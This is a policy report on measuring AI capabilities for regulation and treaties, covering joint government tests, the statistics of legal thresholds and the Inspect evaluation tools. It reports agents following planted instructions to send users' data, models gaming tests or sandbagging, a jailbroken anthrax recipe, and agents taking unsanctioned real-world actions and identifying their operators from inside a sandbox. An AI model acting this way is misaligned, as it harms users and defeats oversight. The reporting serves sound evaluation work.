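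### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a treaty does not require measurement either. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it had less to lose than in a nuclear agreement.

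The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments that suspected the truth had no way to test this explanation. Most of what they later learned about Biopreparat came from a senior scientist who defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

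Inspectors might not have caught the breach sooner, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons. The defector showed that a breach can be discovered without any measurement. But other governments could not count on a defector, and until one came forward they could do little more than voice suspicions that Moscow denied.

### Shared tests for chemicals

National regulators have an advantage over treaty negotiators because they can order a company to hand over data. In chemical safety, the laws came before the shared methods. The US Congress passed a law on industrial chemicals in 1976, and the European Community adopted a directive in 1979 that required companies to submit test data on new chemicals. Countries wanted different tests, so a company selling one substance in several markets might have to repeat the same animal experiments for each.

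In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a common set of test guidelines and a rule on the mutual acceptance of data. A guideline tells a laboratory how to run a particular test. For an animal study, it specifies how many animals to use, how long to dose them and what to record. The laboratory must also follow rules on record-keeping and quality control, known as good laboratory practice, and government inspectors check that it does. If it meets both requirements, regulators in the other member countries must accept its data. The record-keeping rules arose because American investigators in the 1970s found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had been inventing results.

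Countries share only the evidence and still decide for themselves whether a chemical is too dangerous to sell, which makes the system much easier to join than a common licensing law would be. It also avoids a dispute like the 1959 one over seismographs, because everyone agrees on the method before anyone knows which side the result will favour. Shared measurement made the rules cheaper to follow and their results harder to dispute, but chemical regulation was possible without it.

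### The weaker claim

These cases suggest that measurement is a prerequisite for reliably enforcing some rules, but not for agreeing on them. Governments can agree on a rule before anyone can measure compliance with it, and good measurement will not make them agree. However, nobody can reliably enforce a rule about what a thing does without a way of measuring it that the people judging the case accept. Better measurement also widens the range of rules that a party may accept if it refuses to be bound by promises it cannot check.

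The first premise of the option-value argument, that enforceable rules on AI models need measurement, holds for rules about capability or behaviour, but the stronger claim of "no treaty without measurement" does not. That claim can also do harm, because opponents of a rule can always ask for better measurement first. Johnson describes some American demands for verification during the Cold War as "impossibilist". Norwegian and Brazilian officials seem to have had this danger in mind when they proposed a new UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, modelled partly on the seismologists' group. They called such work "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

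### Where AI models differ from bombs

Nuclear explosions send seismic waves across borders, so Western stations could record Soviet tests for decades without Soviet permission. AI models give off no comparable signal of their abilities, so somebody has to run a model to measure them, usually with its owner's cooperation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to verify them reliably to other parties. It describes computing hardware as more promising to verify, which is physical, countable and hard to hide in large amounts. Counting chips is therefore closer to seismic monitoring, but it gives only indirect evidence of what a model can do.

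Cheating on a model test may also be much cheaper than hiding a bomb test. To try out Latter's idea, the United States planned a $3.2 million underground cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity. An AI developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model on them. Harack (2026) therefore argues in *AI Verification* that the test may have to stay secret from the developer while the model stays secret from the tester. This secrecy would make it harder to copy the expert group, whose members earned trust by working out their methods together in the open. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which a bomb cannot do.

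The largest difference is probably the pace of change. The rock under Kazakhstan was the same in 1996 as in 1963, so each recorded explosion helped seismologists interpret the next one, and the group's 1978 design became the basis of today's network. AI models change from month to month. A group that spent twenty years perfecting a set of tests would end up with good tests for models that nobody used any more. Its data formats and its experience of running joint trials would be more likely to last than the tests.

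## When a test result can support a legal decision

If a regulator blocks the sale of an AI model because of a test score, the company can challenge the score in court, and its engineers will usually know the model better than the regulator's do. To withstand that challenge, the score has to meet the EU Code's three standards of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The testers also need to have properly elicited the model's ability and set the pass mark before they saw the results. Several governments have run joint tests, and their published results show how easily testers can fail to meet each of these requirements.

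### The joint testing exercises

The governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

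Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's second joint exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, which tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Every member except the United States took part.

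Singapore led the half of the testing that covered fraud and leaks of private information. Two models, A and B, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Human reviewers decided whether the agent had acted safely, and two other models judged the same runs. Model A passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B passed 14% to 35%. Neither model was consistently safer in one language than another across the kinds of task.

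The other half tested hacking. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two openly released models, E and F, "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to get past some form of protection to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). Each model had ten attempts at every task, and the testers then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

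### How scores go wrong

The instructions for one Intercode puzzle told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was called encrypt.py. This error caused four of the ten attempts to fail, and the log recorded each as the model's failure. A keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A stronger model could probably have worked around many of these problems, but the scores may still be too low. Poor internal validity can also make scores too high. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns of models that look up the answers online or switch off the checks that would have caught a wrong answer.

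The Farsi results are a good example of weak external validity. On the tasks about private information, Model B passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that read the logs thought the model seemed safer in Farsi only because it was worse at following instructions in that language, including malicious ones. The team predicted that models would become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. If the team was right, a regulator who had certified Model B as safe for Farsi speakers would have been relying on a weakness that the next version might not have.

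Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while remarking that such simulations should be used responsibly. It is hard to know what that agent would have done with a real application form.

Reproducing a result requires a complete and consistent record. Canada's appendix gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%, perhaps because the two teams treated unclassifiable runs differently. The main text contains a worse error. Its statistical analysis finds that more random output hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected, but the summary of key findings reverses the two models. Such an error matters more in a lawsuit than in a research report, because the other side could use it to discredit the evidence. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep every input and output, the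 exact version of the model and the test code, and the name of the company that hosted the model. The host matters because nominally the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts.

Model F abandoned about 40% of the runs it failed under the standard instructions, often long before it had used up its allowance of computation. This makes its results hard to interpret as a measure of ability, since a criminal using the model would presumably tell it to keep going. Testers can also overdo elicitation by adjusting their instructions until the model does well on the questions that produce the final score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and advises evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another that they have not looked at.

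The pass mark includes the rule for counting successes, which can greatly change the score. Seah and colleagues report that Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others. All 45 count as solved if one success in ten is enough, and none do if all ten attempts must succeed. The choice of rule therefore moves the score by 57 percentage points with no change in what the model did. A regulator or company that chooses the rule after the test can get almost any result.

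The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the testers write down and approve their plan before they start. This reassures outsiders only if they can see the plan, and the White House's testing framework was unpublished. A company that fails a test with a secret threshold cannot check whether the threshold was fixed in advance, though it may well have been.

### Twenty-four out of forty

Suppose a law imposes duties on any model that can solve more than half of a certain class of hacking tasks, and a model solves 24 out of 40. Its score is 60%, but with so few tasks it may have been lucky. For a score p on n tasks, the standard approximation for the range of plausible true success rates is

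95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, it scores 60% with a margin of error of 15 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%. That interval includes the 50% threshold, so the regulator cannot say with 95% confidence that the model is over it. If the model solves 240 of 400 tasks, the score is the same but the margin shrinks to about 5 points. The interval is then 55% to 65%, which is entirely above the threshold.

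A score of 60% clears the line if the test has at least about 93 tasks. That number is optimistic for planning, because a model with a true rate of 60% will often score a little less. On a 40-task test, such a model would have to solve at least 26 tasks to clear the line, and would do so only about one time in three.

A score of 24 out of 40 is too weak to show at 95% confidence that a model's success rate is either above or below a 50% threshold, so whichever side must prove its case to that standard, regulator or company, loses. Courts need not adopt 95%, which is a scientific convention. Many civil cases are decided on what is more likely than not, and someone who started with no view about the model's success rate would now think there is about a 90% chance that it exceeds 50%. A law that sets a threshold should therefore also specify how sure the regulator has to be.

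Testers cannot turn 40 tasks into 400 by giving the model ten attempts at each. If a model always solves the same 24 tasks and always fails the other 16, ten attempts at each would give 240 successes out of 400. But the testers would have learned nothing new about how it does on other tasks, so the correct interval for its success rate would still be 45% to 75%. Seah and colleagues found that in practice extra attempts reduced the uncertainty up to about the fifth attempt and did little after that.

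Extra attempts are more useful if the law concerns only those 40 tasks. A report from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the wider class they represent. Evaluators often confuse the two and calculate the interval for the wrong one, according to a summary by Future Ethics. NIST tried a better method on 22 models and three sets of questions. The method fits a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is, and can measure uncertainty more precisely from the same data.

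Tuning makes the shortage of tasks worse. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. Cybench has 40 tasks, so this would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. At a score of 60% on 12 tasks, the margin of error is 28 percentage points. A test meant to support legal decisions needs hundreds of tasks, and for professional-level hacking somebody has to write and check them all.

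### When the method moves the score

The interval reflects only chance in which tasks were in the test, not the tester's other choices, which can matter more. When testers in the joint exercise added step-by-step instructions and a worked example to the prompt, Model F's average on Intercode fell from 56.5% to 50.8%. That 5.7-point drop is larger than the 5-point margin on 400 tasks, and could move a model from clearly above a 50% threshold to within the margin of error. Some of the drop may be noise, since an analysis of all the results together found no significant effect from changing the prompt.

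Temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39%. A cut of that size would lower a score of 60% to about 37%.

| What the testers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Model E's score fell sharply at high settings, Model F's hardly changed |
| Wording of the prompt | Up to 5.7 points lower on Intercode, no significant effect overall |
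| Removing one tool | No significant effect overall, but the agents used far more computation |
| Doubling the limit on computation | Almost no extra successes |
| Letting a model judge safety instead of a person | Disagreement on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language |

These results come from two fairly weak models and mild changes to the tools. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through another tool. Seah and colleagues caution that bigger changes or more capable models might give different results. The Korean team also varied the temperature in the safety tests with Model A and found no significant difference, so a tester cannot assume that a setting that is harmless in one test will be harmless in another.

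Using identical settings for every model does not solve the problem. Model F had two further settings that excluded unlikely words, which probably protected it from the high temperature. Model E had no such protection, so the two models were in effect tested under different conditions at the same nominal temperature. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but adapt the prompts and settings to each model when they want to know the most it can do. If a law's threshold refers to the most a model can do, the law or its guidance has to specify how much effort evaluators put into elicitation, because whether a model meets the threshold depends partly on that effort.

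### Declaring the assumptions

No test can cover everything, so a claim that a model is safe always rests partly on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should force developers to state theirs. They list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks dangerous abilities: that the testers have thought of all the relevant ways it could cause harm, that a model that fails the practice task could not do the real, dangerous task by some other route, and that the testers have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

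Claims about a developer's next model require seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear far enough before the dangerous ability, measured in training computation, for someone to notice them and stop training.

These assumptions matter most when the score is low, because passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it. So a test may be good enough to trigger a duty but not good enough to release a company from one.

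Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication would be dangerous, and have outside experts review them. They say development should stop if the justification is inadequate. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about misuse, because testers can work with experts who understand human attackers and can use versions of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify full elicitation for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a model could find a method no human had thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

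The obvious objection is that this rule would halt much of the industry at once, since its proposers say that nobody can yet meet the standard for autonomous harm. They might accept that consequence, but legislators who think they are voting for transparency should know about it. Legislators could adopt the two parts of the proposal separately. Publishing assumptions takes little effort and would help a court decide what to question, even if some companies would fill the list with boilerplate.

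Official guidance has since moved towards disclosure but not towards the halt. In February 2026 the network's members agreed that evaluators who draw conclusions about the real world should explicitly state their justifications and uncertainties, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The NIST report on statistics also favours disclosing the assumptions behind an analysis. Neither sets a penalty for a bad justification. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has since argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details that would help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons.

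### Guidance and formal standards

Most of the practical guidance starts from AI 800-2, a NIST draft of January 2026 that covers tests a computer can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary and asks readers which of its practices are established and which are only emerging. NAAIMES drew on the draft for a guide it published in July. That guide does not cover agents, propensities, attempts to get around safeguards, or the interpretation of results, and a regulator of advanced models would need guidance on all four. The network plans to work on agents next.

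The guide also leaves out studies of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model compared with, for example, an internet search. NIST published a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 and invited comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses for AI.) NIST has also started a voluntary testing programme that uses questions the models have not seen. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tests are not closely related to the dangers that most proposed AI laws address.

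European standards have more legal force. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it has met the matching legal requirements, which is called a "presumption of conformity". The standards were due in August 2025 but slipped to 2026, according to Euronews (2025). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies adopted what they called exceptional measures in October 2025, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aim to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission will review them after that.

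These standards will be of limited use for the most capable general-purpose models. They support the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). For general-purpose models, the voluntary Code of Practice serves in their place for now.

The best-known AI standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not how to test a model. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, sets competence requirements for testing laboratories of any kind. A court could use it to judge whether a laboratory keeps proper records, but not whether a test really measures a model's ability to hack.

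### How early to fix a method

Some people want public standard tests soon. Taylor, who now runs an AI company, argues that federal agencies should buy only AI systems that come with evidence from published tests, including what the testers checked and how uncertain the results are. His precedent is FIPS 140, a standard for encryption products. NIST has run a programme to validate products against it since 1995, and Taylor credits the programme with building the market for trustworthy products. Common tests could also cut companies' costs, as they did in the chemical industry.

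A standard can give legal protection to a bad test. If the encrypt.txt puzzle had been part of an official European test, a company could have benefited from its model's undeserved failure, and a regulator who suspected this would have had to overcome the presumption that the company had complied. Methods for testing agents are still changing quickly. During the joint exercise, the organisers had to rewrite the instructions for the judging models because the first version defined only failures, and the models marked some successful runs as failures. A standard written a few months earlier might have preserved the mistake for years. New models can also make a fixed set of tasks too easy to be informative.

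Encryption is an imperfect precedent. Engineers can publish an encryption method because its security depends on a secret key, which users can change. A published test question is more like a published key, since a developer can train a model on it. The precedent supports publishing the procedure and keeping the questions private, as NIST's new programme does.

A regulator could already require evaluators to keep full logs, report uncertainty intervals, separate tuning tasks from final tasks, and choose the counting rule in advance. Nothing in the joint exercise suggests that evaluators will later regret these practices. The tasks themselves are less settled, so the regulator could keep them in a list that it can revise without a new law. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* similarly recommends balancing standard methods with tests adapted to local languages and uses.

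Revising the list of tasks creates a problem that also arose in the test-ban talks, where one seismic threshold would have set two different limits. Completing half of a new, harder set of tasks is a different threshold from completing half of the old set. The regulator would have to run the same models on both sets and adjust the threshold to match, or the legal limit would change whenever the test was updated.

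## Shared testing software: Inspect and the tools around it

To test the same models on an old and a new set of tasks, a regulator needs software that runs both sets in the same way. The best-known option is Inspect, which UK AISI released as open-source software in spring 2024, so anyone may read, use and change its code.

### From question to logged score

A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset is a table of questions with the correct answers or instructions for marking them. The solver is the series of steps that produces an answer, which can range from asking the model a single question to running an agent for hours. The scorer marks the result. Together, the three parts are called a "task" in Inspect, although evaluators also use that word for a single puzzle.

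UK AISI's online manual, *Inspect*, has a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater. The correct answer is "pantry", because she moved it herself. If the question were about Noah, who missed the move, the answer would be "bucket".

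The evaluator starts the test with a one-line command that names the test file and the model. Inspect then handles each question in five steps:

1. It adds an instruction to reason step by step.
2. It sends the question to the model and collects the answer.
3. It asks the model to criticise that answer and improve it.
4. It gives the final answer and the correct one to a marking model, which decides whether they agree.
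5. It writes the score to a log, along with the messages that led to it.

The example needs a marking model because the answers are free text. A program that accepted only the exact answer "pantry" would reject "Hannah would check the pantry first". But marking models make mistakes too, as the governments' joint exercise showed. An evaluator who doubts a mark can open the log and read the answer.

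The evaluator can test another company's model by changing the model's name in the command. If she wants to know whether the self-criticism helps, she deletes one line of the test file and runs it again.

### Running a model's code safely

In a hacking test, the model has to run commands on a computer, and nobody can be sure in advance what those commands will do. Inspect therefore runs them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands.

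Evaluators can choose among three kinds of sandbox. Docker containers, which are separate compartments on one machine, are the easiest to set up. Kubernetes manages larger collections of containers, and Proxmox simulates whole computers for the riskiest tests. Evaluators also decide which tools the model may use, how strongly to protect the host machine, and whether the model can reach the internet.

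These choices affect both safety and the score. UK AISI's instructions for running Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, warn that the Docker version leaves the network open, and evaluators have to acknowledge the risk in a setting before that version will run. According to NIST, when CAISI searched its old Cybench transcripts for cheating, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a puzzle with help from online answers or walkthroughs, and one in which o3 had.

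UK AISI has had more serious problems in its own tests. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications, includes a 2026 report that agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they install. In a separate experiment that April, an agent inside a sandbox identified UK AISI by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures. A government that adopts the toolkit will still need security staff who can set it up well and monitor the tests.

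### The tools built on Inspect

Inspect Evals is a public collection of ready-made tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. It began in November 2024 with dozens of evaluations, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, and had grown to more than 200 by June 2026. Many started as research code that nobody was maintaining.

Inspect Cyber is for people who build hacking tests. They describe each test in two files, one for the evaluation and one for the computers it needs, and can then produce variants with different instructions or tools. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* says the package also encourages them to check that a test can be solved before they use it on a model.

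Inspect Scout searches logs that are too long for people to read in full. It uses "scanners", which may look for particular words or use a language model to judge each transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is being tested, and for attempts to use missing tools.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show why a regulator might want this. They gave agents the 40 Cybench puzzles ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. Some of the transcripts they read showed agents declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed many refusals because the models phrased them in so many ways. A regulator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models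 were worse at hacking than they were. Scanners that use a language model can recognise more kinds of refusal, but they also make errors, so evaluators have to check a sample of the results by hand.

The Engineering Playbook, which UK AISI released in June 2026, covers the equipment and working methods around these tools. It has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing and running tests |
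| Isolate | Matching the sandbox to the risk |
| Connect | Recording and controlling the use of companies' models, including its cost |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power |
| Scale | Running the largest downloadable models on supercomputers |

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* suggests that organisations use the playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI". UK AISI showed it to the other members of the international testing network in Seoul that July.

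### Who uses the tools

In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI director Beaumont (2025) calls Inspect and its companion tools the world's "most widely used government-backed evaluation tools", but gives no figures. The Playbook announcement says other government institutions have adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

The announcement also overstates one endorsement. It says that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", namely secure sandboxes and tools for examining a model's inner workings. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo used those words for features it expected Inspect to add later. Apollo did adopt Inspect after a three-month trial and retired its own framework.

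Users' own technical reports are better evidence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a leading Chinese model, used Inspect's built-in agent. CAISI also rebuilt ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, to run in Inspect. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the agency worked with Scout's developers to design features. METR, another independent evaluator, has moved its main measurements to Inspect, and its *Vivaria* advises new projects to consider Inspect instead of METR's own tool. Canada's Vector Institute, which helped create Inspect Evals, uses the collection for its public ranking of models, the *Evaluation Leaderboard*.

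There is less evidence that AI developers use the tools. Beaumont writes that companies use them but doesn't name any of the companies. This matters because developers run the tests that a regulator would most want to repeat.

The EU's AI Office is also buying software of this kind. One of the six lots in its €9.08 million tender for technical help covers an interface for testing agents, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. The contractor could build it on Inspect or on something else.

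### What a regulator or treaty body gains

With a shared tool, two parties can run the same test. When METR switched from Vivaria to Inspect, it measured how much the software affects a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. METR (2026) ran five models through its original tasks on both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. The margins of error were wide, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's instructions and supporting code helped them slightly. On a newer set of tasks, the three models METR compared had very similar time horizons on both systems.

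These differences are mostly small, but a small difference could decide a case near a legal threshold. Using Inspect does not remove such differences unless the parties also agree on the settings. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting code and computing budget. In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. The two institutes do not explain the gap, some of which may be due to chance.

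The parties must also use the same version of the software. The release history in UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten new versions in August 2026.

Shared logs let one party check another's scoring without access to the model. Suppose a company passes any agent that refuses a harmful request at some point, while the regulator would fail an agent that refuses and then complies. If the company hands over its logs, the regulator can apply its own rule to the same answers. CAISI found the Cybench cheating by searching transcripts it already had, and a regulator that discovered a flaw in a test could likewise use old logs to reconsider past decisions.

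A treaty body could agree in advance on the test file, software version and log format, which would make arguments like the one over seismographs in 1959 less likely. The parties would not all have to use Inspect, since Scout can read logs from several other tools, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, built Scout with UK AISI. The parties would probably not exchange every log, because the log of a successful hacking test also shows how to carry out the attack.

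The third benefit is that shared software makes it cheaper to start testing. The software is free, and most of the tests in Inspect Evals need only half a gigabyte of available memory, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). A small institute could run its first tests on an ordinary laptop, although some agent tests need up to 32 gigabytes. The larger saving is in engineers' time, because a new team does not have to design its own sandboxes and log viewer. The team still has to pay its staff and, for commercial models, the developer's usage fees.

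### What the software cannot supply

Inspect can run a bad test without any sign that something is wrong. An error like the one in the encrypt.txt puzzle may cause models to fail unfairly in the same way in every laboratory, and the matching results will look more reliable than they are. People have to judge whether a test is valid, meaning that it measures the right thing.

Strong elicitation also depends on the evaluator. CAISI used a special prompt from GLM-5.2's developer for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Inspect can add such a prompt to every question, but the evaluator has to know it exists or think of trying it.

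Software also cannot give a regulator access to a model. When CAISI measured the abilities of leading American models for comparison, it used versions that lacked some of the public versions' safeguards. If a model runs only on a company's servers, a regulator can get such a version only if the company agrees to provide it or a law requires the company to do so.

Finally, a log does not prove which model answered. If an evaluator tests a model through a company's online service and the company substitutes a weaker one, the log could look normal. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, by running it on its own servers. It also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Proving a secret model's identity to a rival government is much harder.

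### The risks of relying on one tool

When a regulator and a company use the same code, they also share its bugs. If a faulty scorer marks correct answers as wrong, both will get the same low score, and the second test will seem to confirm the first. Arcadia Impact, which managed Inspect Evals in 2025, asked users for feedback that September and received detailed replies from six UK AISI staff and two from CAISI. They reported problems including tests that crashed, badly configured tools and cheating that went undetected. Some tests also depend on outside software, and updates to it can change how the tests behave without anyone noticing. These faults can spread between governments, because CAISI based its version of Cybench on the public one.

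Funding is another weakness. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got enough for 1.2. It then sought $50,000 through Manifund, a website for charitable grants, which individual grantmakers provided. Meridian Labs has built on the work of another programmer on Inspect, who also appealed for funding on Manifund and was still looking for money for the following month. These sums are tiny next to the budget that Fist and colleagues propose for CAISI, so a few governments could easily remove this risk by sharing the cost.

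A London nonprofit, Generality Labs, has since taken over Inspect Evals. It accepts code only from contributors it has approved and asks everyone else to report faults and upload the logs that show them. This should keep out some bad code, but it means fewer people can fix faults.

Inspect's open licence is a good answer to the fear that Britain might withdraw the tool or secretly control it. Anyone may inspect, copy and change the code, so another government could continue from the latest version if Britain stopped funding it, and a state that suspected a hidden flaw could look for one. However, a government that took over the code would need engineers who understood it, and Inspect relies on about 40 other software packages that also change. A treaty body could audit one version and require everyone to use it, but that version would lack later repairs and might be unable to test models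 that needed newer features.

Open code protects less well against ordinary bugs, since people can read a program and still miss its mistakes. A better check is to repeat some of the tests on separate software, as METR did when it compared Inspect with Vivaria. This is becoming harder as evaluators retire their own tools. METR is winding down new work on Vivaria, and Apollo has already stopped building tests on its old framework. Regulators who want a second tool may therefore have to pay someone to maintain one.

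## Trained evaluators: who can do the tests, and how long it takes to build a team

Inspect is free, but people who can design a good test and interpret the results are scarce. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI staff trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This took skill in breaking safeguards, but evaluators also need to know microbiology to judge whether the recipe would work and whether it would help someone who already had a search engine.

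### The skills in one team

A test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus needs several kinds of expertise. A virologist writes laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. A machine-learning engineer gives the model suitable tools and gets it to perform as well as it can. A specialist in experimental design decides how many problems the test needs and which people should attempt them for comparison. The comparison matters because a score of 40% is alarming if practising virologists average 25%, but much less so if they average 90%.

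The team may also need someone with a security clearance to compare the model's answers with classified information about existing pathogens. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues caution against overestimating this need in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, because many biological tests cover ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting.

Few people have even two of these skills, since most virologists have never built an AI agent and most engineers have never worked in a virology laboratory. People who are good at machine learning can also earn seven-figure pay packages at the top AI companies, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Security clearances further limit who can do the work. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that British vetting is slow and can exclude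 experts from classified discussions if they have not lived in the country for long. An institute that recruits worldwide may therefore employ excellent evaluators who cannot see the classified information most relevant to their tests.

### Staff, money and hiring rules

UK AISI sets pay for its technical specialists outside the usual civil service framework, according to one of its vacancies on the job site Jobs Radar. The European Commission's AI Office has to follow the Commission's staff rules. Transformer reports that the office takes several months to hire, that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, and that pressure to balance 27 nationalities slows hiring further. One of Transformer's sources works for the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Transformer's publisher, but an Irish member of the European Parliament and a consultant on EU staffing made similar complaints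 about pay.

| | UK AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit, and some elsewhere |
| Funding | £360 million in total | €46.5 million (2025 estimate) |
| Pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
| Nationality | Almost any, for many technical roles | EU citizens only |

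UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, so the New York Times's figure of about 100 employees probably leaves out everyone else.

The American centre has much less money. IFP, the think tank behind the low-regret recommendations, puts the centre's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. This is higher than the usual figure of $10 million because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, which would just cover that minimum. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

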